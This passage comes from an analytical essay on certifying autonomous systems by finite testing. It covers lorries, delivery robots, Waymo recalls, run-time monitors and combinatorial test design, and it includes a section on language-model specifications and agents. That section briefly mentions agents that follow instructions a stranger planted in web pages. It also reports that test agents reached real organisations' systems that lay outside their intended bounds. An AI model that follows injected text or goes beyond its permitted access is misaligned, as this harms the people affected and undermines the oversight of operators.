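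Scheidt and Piatko present these as partial examples, so the gaps are not evidence that a complete version is impossible. But each step down the table loses something. Besides stopping, traffic law also covers who goes first and what to do when a police officer waves the lorry through. The measure for the decision to stop only repeats the requirement, and the component figures, though exact, no longer refer to the law.

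They also rest on unstated assumptions. A lorry that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared can stop within 50 metres only if it is travelling at about 18 metres per second (65 kilometres per hour) or less. At 25 metres per second it needs about 91 metres, so a detector that meets its specification would pick up the sign too late for the lorry to stop. The figure of 99.999 per cent also leaves open which signs it covers. At that rate, a fleet that passes 50,000 signs a day would miss one every two days on average, and the misses might be scattered or might all occur at one bent sign behind a tree.

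Like the delivery drone with its two licensed modules, the lorry can fail even when every component meets its requirement. Suppose the lorry needs 7 seconds to clear a junction, and its tracker estimates that a car 190 metres away is approaching at 25 metres per second. At that speed the car would arrive in 7.6 seconds, so the lorry pulls out. If the car is really travelling at 29 metres per second, which is within the permitted error, it arrives in under 6.6 seconds, before the lorry has cleared the junction. The permitted tracking error should have been derived from the time the lorry needs.

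Leahy and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a requirement for less than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Engineers of conventional systems derive reliability figures for sensors, actuators and controls from such a target. For systems that reason in new ways, Leahy and colleagues call for research into how to verify that the derivation is correct and complete.

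### Three levels of behaviour

An oracle for the lorry needs the three parts that Tate and colleagues list. The standard might be a complete stop before the line. The comparison would use the lorry's measured position and speed, and the score might be either pass or fail, or the distance left to the line.

Each part can fail separately. The standard might require the lorry to stop at a line where a hedge hides the crossing traffic. The comparison might rely on the lorry's own estimate of its position, so a one-metre error could both cause an overrun and hide it. The score might be too coarse. Scheidt and Piatko distinguish measures of performance, which a system passes or fails, from measures of effectiveness, which record how well it did. A delivery drone that finds the right house by random search passes on performance but may arrive very late.

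The appendix on oracles in the technical volume sorts behaviour into three levels. The top level covers outcomes such as obeying traffic laws and not causing accidents, which it describes as straightforward to judge. The bottom level covers details such as the voltage on a circuit, for which the engineers know the expected range. The middle level is "good driving", which includes not hesitating too long at a stop sign, not choosing too many left turns at busy times, and not braking so sharply that passengers are uncomfortable. No single instrument can measure these, and some may need the subjective judgement of experts. According to the appendix, this level is likely to be the hardest to turn into oracles and the most useful as evidence for a licence. Human-machine teamwork is difficult to judge for similar reasons, and the Department of Defense's 2025 guidance describes the available measures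 of it as neither comprehensive nor mature.

An unreliable judge can make a test useless even if the judge never misses a failure. Suppose an examiner fails one good trip in 1,000, perhaps for a pause that most people would consider prudent. A perfect delivery robot would then have only a 5 per cent chance of being judged faultless on all 2,995 trips that a limit of one failure in 1,000 requires.

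The top level is also harder to specify than it looks. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot prevent another driver from hitting it. A ban on all collisions would therefore rule out driving. The requirement must instead be that the car does not cause collisions, and judging that requires a definition of cause.

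### A following distance in numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed such a definition, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It interprets the legal duty to take reasonable care in exact terms. They wanted the definition to agree with human judgement, to allow driving that does not block traffic, and to be simple enough for engineers to prove that a car follows it. It rests on five common-sense rules, the first of which is not to hit anyone from behind.

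To make that rule exact, they consider the worst case that a following driver should reasonably expect. The car in front brakes hard. The car behind may still be accelerating during its response time, and then brakes to a stop. The smallest safe gap is

d = v₁r + ½ar² + (v₁ + ar)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ is the speed of the car in front and r is the response time. The car behind accelerates by at most a while responding and then brakes by at least b. The car in front brakes by at most B.

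Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, r is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. The car behind covers 10.25 metres while responding, reaches 21 metres per second, and needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 25 metres. The gap must therefore be about 40.4 metres. If the car behind can brake at 6 instead of 4, a gap of 22.0 metres is enough.

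Whenever the gap is too small, the car behind must respond within these limits and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this never hits the car in front, assuming the car in front does not reverse or brake harder than B. If the car in front brakes at 10 m/s², the safe gap is 45.4 metres, and a car that kept exactly to the rule could collide. Setting B very high would cover nearly every driver, but the required gap would then be 65.4 metres, as if the car in front were stationary, which is too much for normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values, and they accept that wet or icy roads need different ones.

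A rule about the car's behaviour thus contains assumptions about its environment. Tests can show that the car keeps a gap of 40.4 metres, but only evidence from the road can show whether other drivers ever brake harder than 8 metres per second squared.

A formal proof still needs such assumptions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) analyses the same rules with mathematical models of moving cars. When two cars approach each other in one lane, each has to allow for the other's response time and stopping distance. If both travel at 20 metres per second and brake at 4 metres per second squared, the safe gap is about 131 metres. The models treat driving in the same direction and in opposite directions separately because they assume a car must stop and change gear before switching from one to the other, which is not true of a car that rolls backwards down a hill.

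### From a verdict to a margin

Temporal logic is a way of writing requirements about what happens over time. Edmonson and Chaki trace its use in verifying software to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. Earlier methods specified what must be true before and after a program ran, which suited programs that finish. A lorry's software keeps reacting to events, so its requirements need terms such as "always" and "eventually".

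When the requirement concerns measured quantities, the same formula can give a number as well as a pass or fail. Take the rule that the gap must always be at least d. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second each time the gap is measured, and the measurements are 55, 47, 41.2 and 44 metres, in that order. The car passes, and its margin is the smallest value of the gap minus d, about 0.8 metres. A negative margin means the car broke the rule. In general, "always" takes the smallest value over time and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

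These operations cover more complicated rules. Suppose the car must brake by at least 4 metres per second squared within half a second whenever the gap is too small. Then, at every moment, either the gap must be long enough or the car must brake that hard within half a second. The margin at each moment is the larger of the two differences, and the margin for the trip is the smallest of these. Because one difference is in metres and the other in metres per second squared, the testers have to decide how many metres of gap count as much as one metre per second squared of braking.

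A margin helps testers distinguish a car that barely passed from one that passed easily, but it cannot correct a bad rule. If drivers in front may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², the margin of 0.8 metres becomes a shortfall of about 4.2 metres in the same recording. The logic also doesn't determine what counts as good driving. A formula can require the lorry to set off within 3 seconds of the junction becoming clear, but people still have to agree on the 3 seconds. How the machine behaves between tests determines whether a wide margin is also evidence about untested situations.

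### The case against completeness

Leahy and colleagues hold that an autonomous system can be verified only against precise, consistent and complete requirements, but they doubt that existing methods can produce them. People expect a human decision-maker to do what is reasonable, and it is very hard to write down what that means in every situation. This is hardest when good behaviour is no longer possible. If a vehicle's brakes weaken, a monitor can detect the change, but someone must already have decided whether the vehicle should brake earlier, avoid hazardous conditions or stop altogether.

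Following a rule can also be wrong. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a car that briefly crosses to the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. Like Tate, they argue that certifiers may have to consider why a system acted. One car might speed because it has misread the limit, and another because speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. An outside observer would see the same behaviour, so a set R that contains only inputs and driving actions cannot separate the two cases unless the inputs differ. Whether speeding to avoid harm is allowed also varies between countries. According to Fisher and colleagues, German law at the time did not permit speeding even to save a life.

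Ethical and social expectations are even harder to specify. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) argue in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that programmers can build general moral guidelines into a machine only in reduced form, by fixing one meaning for terms that people interpret according to context. A robot told not to obstruct pedestrians might keep a minimum distance from them but fail to recognise that it should wait longer for a funeral procession.

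One reply is to rank the rules. Charisi and colleagues describe a system with a strict order of principles, such as doing no harm and not damaging property. Other components report which principles each possible action would violate, and the system chooses the least unethical action. Ranking resolves conflicts between the listed principles, but it doesn't supply missing ones. It also works only if the reports are correct. If the order is absolute, the system could wreck a shop front to avoid slightly bruising someone, unless the ranking also accounts for how serious each violation is.

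Good drafting can prevent some conflicts between rules. Under the following-distance rule, each nearby car sets an upper limit on the driverless car's acceleration, and the driverless car keeps to the lowest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that this would fail if the rules also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, because it might have to accelerate and brake at once.

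Another reply is that the requirements can be learned from cases. Charisi and colleagues cite work by Anderson and Anderson in which a program learned from pairs of actions, one more ethical than the other. Each action was scored on how far it involved features such as harm, benefit or respect for autonomy, and the program inferred a rule for preferring one action to another. People may find it easier to agree on particular cases than on a general rule, but the inferred rule may still be wrong in a new case.

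The most practical reply is to borrow requirements from human licensing. States license teenage drivers without a complete list of what good driving requires. Scheidt and Piatko note that the tests combine written questions with a drive graded by an examiner, and that the system grew out of watching many young drivers over a long period. An authority could use the same manoeuvres and even the same examiners for a driverless lorry, and widen the lorry's licence in stages.

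This reply is more convincing about judging behaviour than about completeness. A driving test can omit a great deal because the candidate is a person. No examiner checks that a learner can tell a child from a picture of a child on a bus. Charisi and colleagues point out that a machine has no common sense unless someone has supplied it, so a list of requirements that is adequate for human drivers may have serious gaps for a driverless lorry.

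Broad wording can always make a standard complete. "Drive with reasonable care" applies to every situation a lorry could meet, but examiners may disagree about what it requires. A rule such as "Keep a gap of 40.4 metres" leaves little room for disagreement but covers only one danger. The finite-suite hypothesis needs requirements that are both broad and exact, which is most plausible for narrow tasks in simple environments.

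### Behaviour specifications for language models

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face this trade-off in an almost unbounded environment. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) combines root-level rules with defaults that users or developers can override. The encyclopaedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)* lists five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root rules, OpenAI's instructions, developers' instructions, users' instructions and guidelines. The levels are a version of ranked rules, because the model should follow the instruction with more authority when two conflict.

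Ranking leaves many cases open. For grey areas, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes rubrics that list considerations without reducing them to a mechanical rule. For actions with side effects, a model should avoid irreversible steps, act in proportion to the task and prevent unpleasant surprises, while still working quickly and effectively. If a model deletes 200 old files to make room for a job, one grader might call this efficient and another reckless, just as graders might disagree about a lorry that hesitates at a stop sign.

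OpenAI also uses examples to show where the boundaries lie. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write it, and demanding an ethical justification first breaks the specification. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a review of the February 2025 version, objects that the examples often assume conveniently easy circumstances. In its 2026 account, OpenAI says the examples usually involve hard requests near an important boundary. Hard examples matter more to a tester because graders are likely to agree on the easy ones.

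OpenAI aims for a complete list of the high-level policies that matter for evaluation, but it does not expect explicit rules to capture everything important about a model's behaviour. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies even more on judgement. It contains a short list of absolute prohibitions and generally favours good values over fixed rules. In both cases, a test's result depends heavily on who interprets the document.

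With its 2026 account, OpenAI released test scenarios that cover as many of the specification's statements as possible, with a few examples for each. OpenAI reports that newer models do broadly better than older ones, but attributes a small part of the improvement to marking older models against more recent policies. A compliance score can therefore change when R changes, even if the model does not. The scenarios can be used to check whether a model follows the listed policies, but not to find what the list leaves out.

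### Evidence that would settle the question

Experiments could show whether people can judge the middle level of behaviour. Several examiners could watch the same recordings of a lorry at junctions, including many borderline cases, and grade them without seeing each other's marks. The same method would work for language models.

The percentage of matching grades is not enough to measure agreement. Suppose two graders each pass 95 of 100 responses and agree on 92 of them. If each had failed five responses at random, they would still be expected to agree on about 90.5. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, is (92 − 90.5)/(100 − 90.5), or about 0.16, where 1 means perfect agreement. Of the nine responses that at least one grader failed, both failed only one, so they hardly agree on violations, which matter most to a licensing authority.

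If examiners agreed closely on the borderline recordings, the authority could use their judgement as an oracle even though nobody had expressed it as a formula. If they did not, the authority would have to make the requirement more exact or stop relying on tests of it.

Completeness is harder to measure, but two teams could estimate it by independently listing the dangers of the same task. Suppose one team finds 60 dangers, the other finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The second team has found two-thirds of the first team's dangers. If its 50 dangers are also two-thirds of all the dangers, there are 75 in total. The teams have listed 70 between them, which leaves five missing. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same things, which is likely when they have similar training.

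The most direct evidence would come from machines in service. Investigators could sort harmful incidents by whether the machine broke a written requirement or met all of them. Incidents in which it met them all reveal gaps in R. If such incidents became rare as a fleet spent longer in service, and stayed rare when new investigators looked for them, the authority would have good reason to treat its requirements as nearly complete for that environment. It would not have this evidence when it granted the first licence.

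## Whether the environment stays within its bounds

Even if the set of requirements is complete, the delivery robot's licence claim covers only the histories in E, the environment that the licence describes. If the robot meets a history outside E, it can injure someone while the claim remains true. Anyone who draws a conclusion from finite tests relies on E, whether they divide inputs into classes, draw random trips or widen a licence in stages. It therefore matters whether an authority can describe E fully and whether the robot stays inside it.

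### Describing the bounds

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), is the international standard for describing a driverless vehicle's operational design domain. It arranges operating conditions in a hierarchy and specifies a format for recording them. The conditions include static attributes, such as road geometry and signs, and dynamic ones, such as weather, light and traffic. A city could describe the delivery robot's domain in the same way, as dry pavements at least 1.5 metres wide, with slopes below 6 per cent, in daylight.

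ISO also distinguishes this domain from the target operational domain, the conditions in which the operator wants to use the vehicle. A robot designed for dry pavements may have to work in a city where it rains on 120 days a year. Rain is then part of the target domain but outside the design domain, so someone has to keep the robot indoors on those days.

*Tests and Audit Requirements*, by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, gives a worked example from PRISSMA, a French research project on approving automated transport. An urban shuttle may travel at up to 50 kilometres per hour on narrow roads, in free-flowing or congested traffic. However, the entry for moving objects is "all mobile objects in urban", which covers a parent with a pushchair, an escaped dog and a mattress blown off a roof rack. The entry specifies where the shuttle will meet moving objects but does not limit what they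 may do.

For one trial, the project also listed which manoeuvres were inside the domain and which were outside. Following another car was inside, while roadworks and roundabouts were outside, the latter because the test track had none. The operator can use a map to keep the shuttle away from roundabouts, since new ones take time to build. Roadworks can appear overnight, so excluding them helps only if someone warns the shuttle or it recognises them when it arrives.

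### From a description to a test case

A domain describes conditions, but testers need particular cases to run. Régnier and colleagues follow a United Nations method that arranges scenarios in three levels. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a car might look like this:

| Level | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in words | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van |
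| Logical | Parameters with ranges | Car at 20 to 50 km/h; pedestrian at 1 to 3 m/s; 5 to 40 metres between them |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | Car at 36 km/h; pedestrian at 1.8 m/s; 14 metres between them |

If testers try ten values of each of three parameters, they have 1,000 concrete cases. With six parameters they would have a million, which a simulator could run.

These cases cover only what the description in words contains. No values of the three parameters can represent a pedestrian who stops halfway and turns back for a dropped glove. Testers can add a parameter for turning back, but only if someone thinks of it, and trying more values of the existing parameters will not show that it is missing.

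### Limits on roads and weather do not limit people

The American vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Five vehicles were queuing at a junction when a pupil got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle ahead, into the path of the Waymo car. The car, travelling at 17 miles per hour, braked but still hit her. She reported minor injuries.

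A description of the road, the light and the weather would have been the same if she had stayed in her seat. An authority could add "no children crossing between queuing cars" to the domain, but the operator could not ensure this.

Bounds can still reduce the harm that other people's behaviour causes. Suppose a car responds in 0.3 seconds and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It needs about 6.4 metres to stop from 17 miles per hour and about 2.8 metres from 10 miles per hour. A lower speed limit near schools would not prevent children from running out, but a car that kept to it could stop in time for more of them.

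An authority that wants to limit people's behaviour has to control who enters. A port or depot can fence out the public and train its staff. The finite-suite hypothesis is therefore much more plausible for a lorry in a container yard than for the same lorry on a high street.

### What safety engineers concede about lists

ISO 21448 is the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. For example, a radar working as designed might misidentify a steel bridge as a stationary lorry.

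The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can deal with a known hazardous scenario by redesigning the vehicle or restricting its use. They cannot do this for an unknown one until they find it, so they search for such scenarios in simulation, on test tracks and on the road.

The standard requires developers to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but not to show that the unknown hazardous group is empty. Under the standard, a list of scenarios may therefore be incomplete when the vehicle enters service, and checking every item on the list will not reveal the missing scenarios.

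Fisher, Collins and colleagues observe in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that certifiers often assume a system will encounter a finite set of hazards, that people can identify these beforehand, and that the set will not change during the system's life. Much of this may be false for complex autonomous systems. The paper adds that a finite description of the real world is likely to be wrong in some way and to need refinement.

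### Three ways for a bound to fail

Bounds can fail to protect the public in three ways, each with its own remedy:

| Failure | Example | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| The bound omits something that matters | The licence excludes rain and darkness but not ice | The description of E |
| The system leaves the bound unnoticed | A shower starts and the robot carries on | The means of detecting the limit |
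| The system misbehaves inside the bound | The robot hits a pedestrian on a dry, bright day | The system's behaviour, S |

The first and third failures can look the same in an accident report, because in both the robot does something unacceptable in conditions its licence permits. They differ in whether the authority should have excluded those conditions or the robot should have coped with them.

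Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026 include a case close to each type. Manufacturers write their own recall reports for NHTSA, so the accounts of the faults are largely Waymo's.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an unoccupied Waymo car came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on. That day Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a fast road might flood from its cars' "approved scope of operation".

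The previous scope had therefore permitted conditions that Waymo now considered too risky, which is the first failure. The third failure also occurred, because the car had detected the water and should have stopped. Waymo could narrow the bounds within a day, but it was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May. Because nobody knows exactly which road will flood, narrowing the bounds meant excluding all times and places with a raised risk, including some where the roads would have stayed passable.

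In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing motorway ramps and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars might enter construction zones because they fail to recognise them or because they give too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

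NHTSA described the zones as closed. Waymo did not state in its recall report whether its operational design domain excluded them, but a closed lane is outside any sensible bound for ordinary driving. Some cars left the bound without detecting it because they failed to recognise the zone, and others left it because they wrongly prioritised another hazard. The remedy addresses both causes by improving recognition and changing the priorities. It also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. Because the Phoenix closures were planned, Waymo also changed its operations to identify such zones before its cars reached them.

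**Stopped school buses.** American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In September 2025, Waymo cars began driving past such buses after stopping or slowing down for them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The software could treat a waiting car as blocking the bus and move it out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

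Waymo's cars drove around stopped school buses even on dry roads in daylight. School buses are common in American cities, so this is misbehaviour inside the bound. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and in October media reports prompted an NHTSA investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). By 17 November Waymo had updated every affected car.

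The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. In clear weather and daylight, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

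In November 2026, NHTSA began to review whether the recall had fixed the defect. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is some evidence of improvement, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation depends on someone reporting the violation.

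Waymo could have handled this failure as it did the flood, by keeping its cars off bus routes at the start and end of the school day, but each exclusion makes the service less useful.

All three faults appeared in one fleet within about eight months. That fleet's reported rate of serious crashes per mile is far lower than that of human drivers. The faults are therefore strong evidence against a claim that the cars behave acceptably throughout E, but much weaker evidence against a claim that they rarely injure anyone.

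### Enforcing the bound in use

An operator can fit a vehicle with a run-time monitor that switches to a safe fallback when the vehicle is about to cross one of its limits, so the operator does not have to assume that it will stay within them. This is the best way to handle the second failure and some cases of the third.

People have traditionally done this job. The Department of Defense described the human operator of an automated system as its ultimate monitor, kill switch and recovery mechanism, and warned that relying on people alone would be neither feasible nor safe as autonomy increased. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an automatic version, the Simplex architecture. It has three parts:

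- an advanced controller that does the work but that nobody has to trust, such as a trained network;
- a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified;
- a monitor that hands control to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the system safe.

The timing of the switch is the difficult part. Suppose the delivery robot must never roll off the kerb. It is D metres from the kerb and moving at speed v. The monitor checks every τ seconds, the network can accelerate the robot by at most a, and the fallback brakes by at least b. The monitor leaves the network in control only if

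D ≥ vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b).

The first two terms add up to the furthest the robot can travel before the next check. The last term is the distance it would then need to stop. With v at 1.5 metres per second, τ at 0.1 seconds, and a at 1 and b at 2 metres per second squared, the limit is about 0.8 metres.

If the condition holds at one check, the robot will still have room to stop at the next, whatever the network does in between. At that check, either the condition holds again or the fallback brakes in the room available. Engineers can repeat this argument for every later check to prove that the robot never crosses the kerb. The proof depends on the monitor, the fallback, the brakes and the measurements of distance and speed, but does not depend on the network's states, training or classes of input.

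Simplex therefore moves much of the testing to smaller components. Nobody can run a complete test suite for the network, but the monitor's logic may be simple enough for one, as the kerb module was. Simplex also helps with prohibitions, which black-box tests can never verify. A monitor can enforce a prohibition, and ordinary tests can show that the robot still delivers parcels.

Those tests are necessary because a robot that stops all the time is safe but useless. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 6,000 checks in a ten-minute trip. If each check has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm, false alarms will interrupt about 45 per cent of trips.

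Fisher and colleagues apply the same idea to a whole licence. They propose that an autonomous system carry a "safety model" of the limits within which the regulator certified it, and a "self model" of how its parts should behave. The system uses these to detect when it has left its certified bounds or is in danger of leaving them. It can then act to stop the problem from getting worse, but it does not certify itself for the new conditions.

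### Where monitors fail

A monitor cannot enforce a limit that it cannot sense. Suppose wet leaves halve the robot's braking to 1 metre per second squared and the monitor does not detect this. In the worst case, the robot has 0.64 metres left when the fallback takes over and needs 1.28 metres to stop, so it stops 0.64 metres beyond the kerb. The proof is still valid, but it assumes a higher b than the robot now has.

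Fisher and colleagues compare two sensor faults, one easier to detect than the other. If a sensor should report 20 times a second but reports only 10 times, the system can detect the fault by counting the reports. If the sensor reports on time but has lost its calibration, the system needs another way to tell that the data are wrong. A monitor that relies on the same camera as the network may fail at the same time as the network. A rule to stop in closed lanes would not have helped the Waymo cars that did not recognise a closed lane, unless another source had warned them of the closure.

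Asking a person does not always solve this. In the January school-bus case, the car detected uncertainty at the right moment and stopped, but then drove on because the remote worker gave the wrong answer.

Simplex also needs a fallback that is safe in every situation where the monitor might switch to it. Braking is usually safe for a small robot on a pavement, but not for a car on a level crossing, and a drone in the air cannot safely stop its motors.

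The fallback itself can cause harm. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Pulling over is a sensible response to many collisions, but the car mistook this one for a side impact and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. The car was on an ordinary city street, so it misbehaved inside the bound.

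A fallback that works for one car can also fail for a fleet. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a December 2025 power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that some froze and caused traffic jams. In a statement quoted by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, Waymo explained that a spike in these requests had created a backlog.

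Suppose remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive two. If a power cut raises the number to 15, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait half an hour. Tests of a single car at a dark signal would not reveal this delay, because its request would get an immediate answer. Stanford CIS also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. A bound that describes the surroundings of one vehicle can therefore omit the condition of the fleet.

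### Free text and live tools

Language-model agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands or sending emails. Their inputs are especially hard to bound. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 10^470 messages that are 100 items long. The greater difficulty is that text has no attribute comparable to wind speed that separates easy messages from dangerous ones. A limit on length or language excludes many messages but hardly restricts what a sender can request.

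Live tools add inputs that other people control. A web page can change after the test, and a stranger may have added instructions that the agent then follows. Operators can limit the agent's actions more easily than its inputs. For example, a separate program could confine the agent to one folder, whatever it reads. But such a program can enforce only limits that it can check. It can check whether a file is in the folder, but not reliably whether an email will mislead its reader.

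The barriers also have to work. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had reached the computer systems of real organisations. The tests were meant to exclude those systems, but the testers' equipment did not enforce that bound.

### Measuring how often the bounds fail

Records from service could show how much a description of E leaves out. For each of 10,000 randomly chosen trips, reviewers could note the most unusual condition the robot met. If 12 kinds of condition appeared exactly once, a method devised by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good would put the chance of a new kind on the next trip at about 12 in 10,000, or one in 830. Most new kinds would probably be harmless. If this estimate fell steadily as the records grew, the authority could be more confident that its description omitted little, at least while the streets and seasons stayed the same.

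Investigators need an independent record to find out how often a system leaves its bounds unnoticed. They could compare a car's logs with a register of road closures, or a robot's logs with readings from a nearby rain gauge. Testers could also stage exits from the domain. If the robot recognised all 299 randomly chosen exits in time, the authority could say with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of exits of that kind. Each test should continue until the fallback has finished, and some should involve many vehicles calling for help at once.

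An operator of a fenced yard might pass all these checks before its first licence, since it controls most of what enters. In a city, the most important records would come from the vehicles' own service. If they showed that new conditions were rare and that the vehicles recognised nearly every exit from E and ended it safely, the authority could treat E as a limit that holds in practice. If vehicles kept entering excluded conditions without noticing, even a suite that was conclusive for every history in E would leave part of their use untested.

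## Whether results carry over to untested inputs

Suppose the city's requirements for the delivery robot are complete and the robot operates only on dry pavements in daylight. Even if it has passed every test, the city needs a reason to believe that it will behave acceptably after permitted histories that nobody tested. That reason has to include an assumption about the robot's actual behaviour, S. Under some assumptions, passing a finite set of tests proves that the robot will behave acceptably after every permitted history, but real systems may not satisfy those assumptions.

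### How far one passed test reaches

As with the following distance, a test can yield a margin as well as a pass. Let M(x) be the margin for input x, so that behaviour is acceptable when M(x) is zero or more. Suppose the margin changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. If the robot passes a test at x with margin m, then for any other input y

M(y) ≥ m − L × (distance from x to y).

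The right-hand side is zero or more whenever y lies within m/L of x. The test at x therefore shows that the system meets the requirement at every input within that distance, and a finite suite is conclusive if these neighbourhoods cover every possible input. This covering argument assumes only a limit on how fast behaviour varies from one input to the next, whereas uniformity assumes that the system treats a whole class of inputs alike.

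Suppose testers scale every input to run from 0 to 1 and measure distance by the variable that differs most. If L is 1 and every test passes with a margin of at least 0.1, each test reaches 0.1 in either direction. The values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 then cover one variable, and the suite needs every combination of them:

| Variables | Tests if L = 1 | Tests if L = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 100,000 |
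| 10 | about 9.8 million | 10 billion |
| 20 | about 9.5 × 10^13 | 10^20 |

A firm could run 3,125 physical tests in a few months. Running the suite for 20 variables at a million simulated tests a second would take about three years if L were 1 and about 3 million years if L were 2. The delivery robot would need far more tests than either of these suites, because each of the 6,000 sensor readings in a ten-minute trip counts as a variable if the robot can remember it.

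The argument also fails if nobody knows L. Testers can divide the difference between two margins by the distance between the inputs, but the steepest slope they find is only a lower bound on L. Two neighbouring tests at 0.1 and 0.3 might both pass with a margin of 0.1, giving a slope of zero. If L is really 10, the margin halfway between them could be as low as −0.9.

Sometimes no finite L exists. For example, if a robot at a kerb waits when the nearest car is 60 metres away but crosses when the car is 60.1 metres away, a tiny change in input produces a large jump in the robot's distance from traffic. Testers can cover each side of the jump separately if they know where it is, but for a trained network they usually do not. Autopilots that pass one traffic test but fail an easier one may have such jumps in unexpected places.

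Engineers who can read a network's weights can calculate an upper limit on L by multiplying together the greatest amplification in each layer. For six layers that each amplify a change at most threefold, the limit is 3^6, or 729. This limit is valid, but with a required margin of 0.1, engineers would have to test 3,645 values of each variable, or run about 6 × 10^17 tests for five variables. The true L may be much smaller, since the largest amplifications in different layers rarely coincide, but engineers cannot establish that from this calculation.

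### Failures that need only a few conditions

Combinatorial testing instead assumes that a few conditions are enough to trigger any failure. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, bases this assumption on records of real software failures. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes research that included 15 years of medical device recalls. One failure occurred only when an altitude adjustment was zero and the total flow was also below 2.2 litres per minute.

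Most failures that NIST studied involved one or two conditions, and progressively fewer involved three or more. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) published part of the evidence in *Software fault interactions and implications for software testing*. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, all or nearly all the failures in thousands of reports involved no more than six variables.

Testers use this pattern by building a covering array, a suite in which every combination of t settings appears at least once. For three on/off switches and t = 2, four tests are enough: one with all the switches off, and three with a different pair on each time. These tests cover all four combinations of every pair of switches, using only half of the eight possible tests.

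The reduction is much larger with 20 variables that take five values each. There are 4,750 pairs of settings, and each test contains 190 of them, so covering every pair takes at least 25 tests. It never takes more than 208, because some test always includes at least one twenty-fifth of the pairs still missing. For combinations of six settings, the same reasoning gives between 15,625 and about 316,000 tests. Even the larger figure is a tiny fraction of the 9.5 × 10^13 possible tests.

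NIST calls testing all combinations of t or fewer parameters "pseudo-exhaustive" if such combinations can trigger every fault. The testers must also choose the right values. Testers who tried only flows of 5, 10 and 15 litres per minute would cover every pair of settings and still miss the fault below 2.2.

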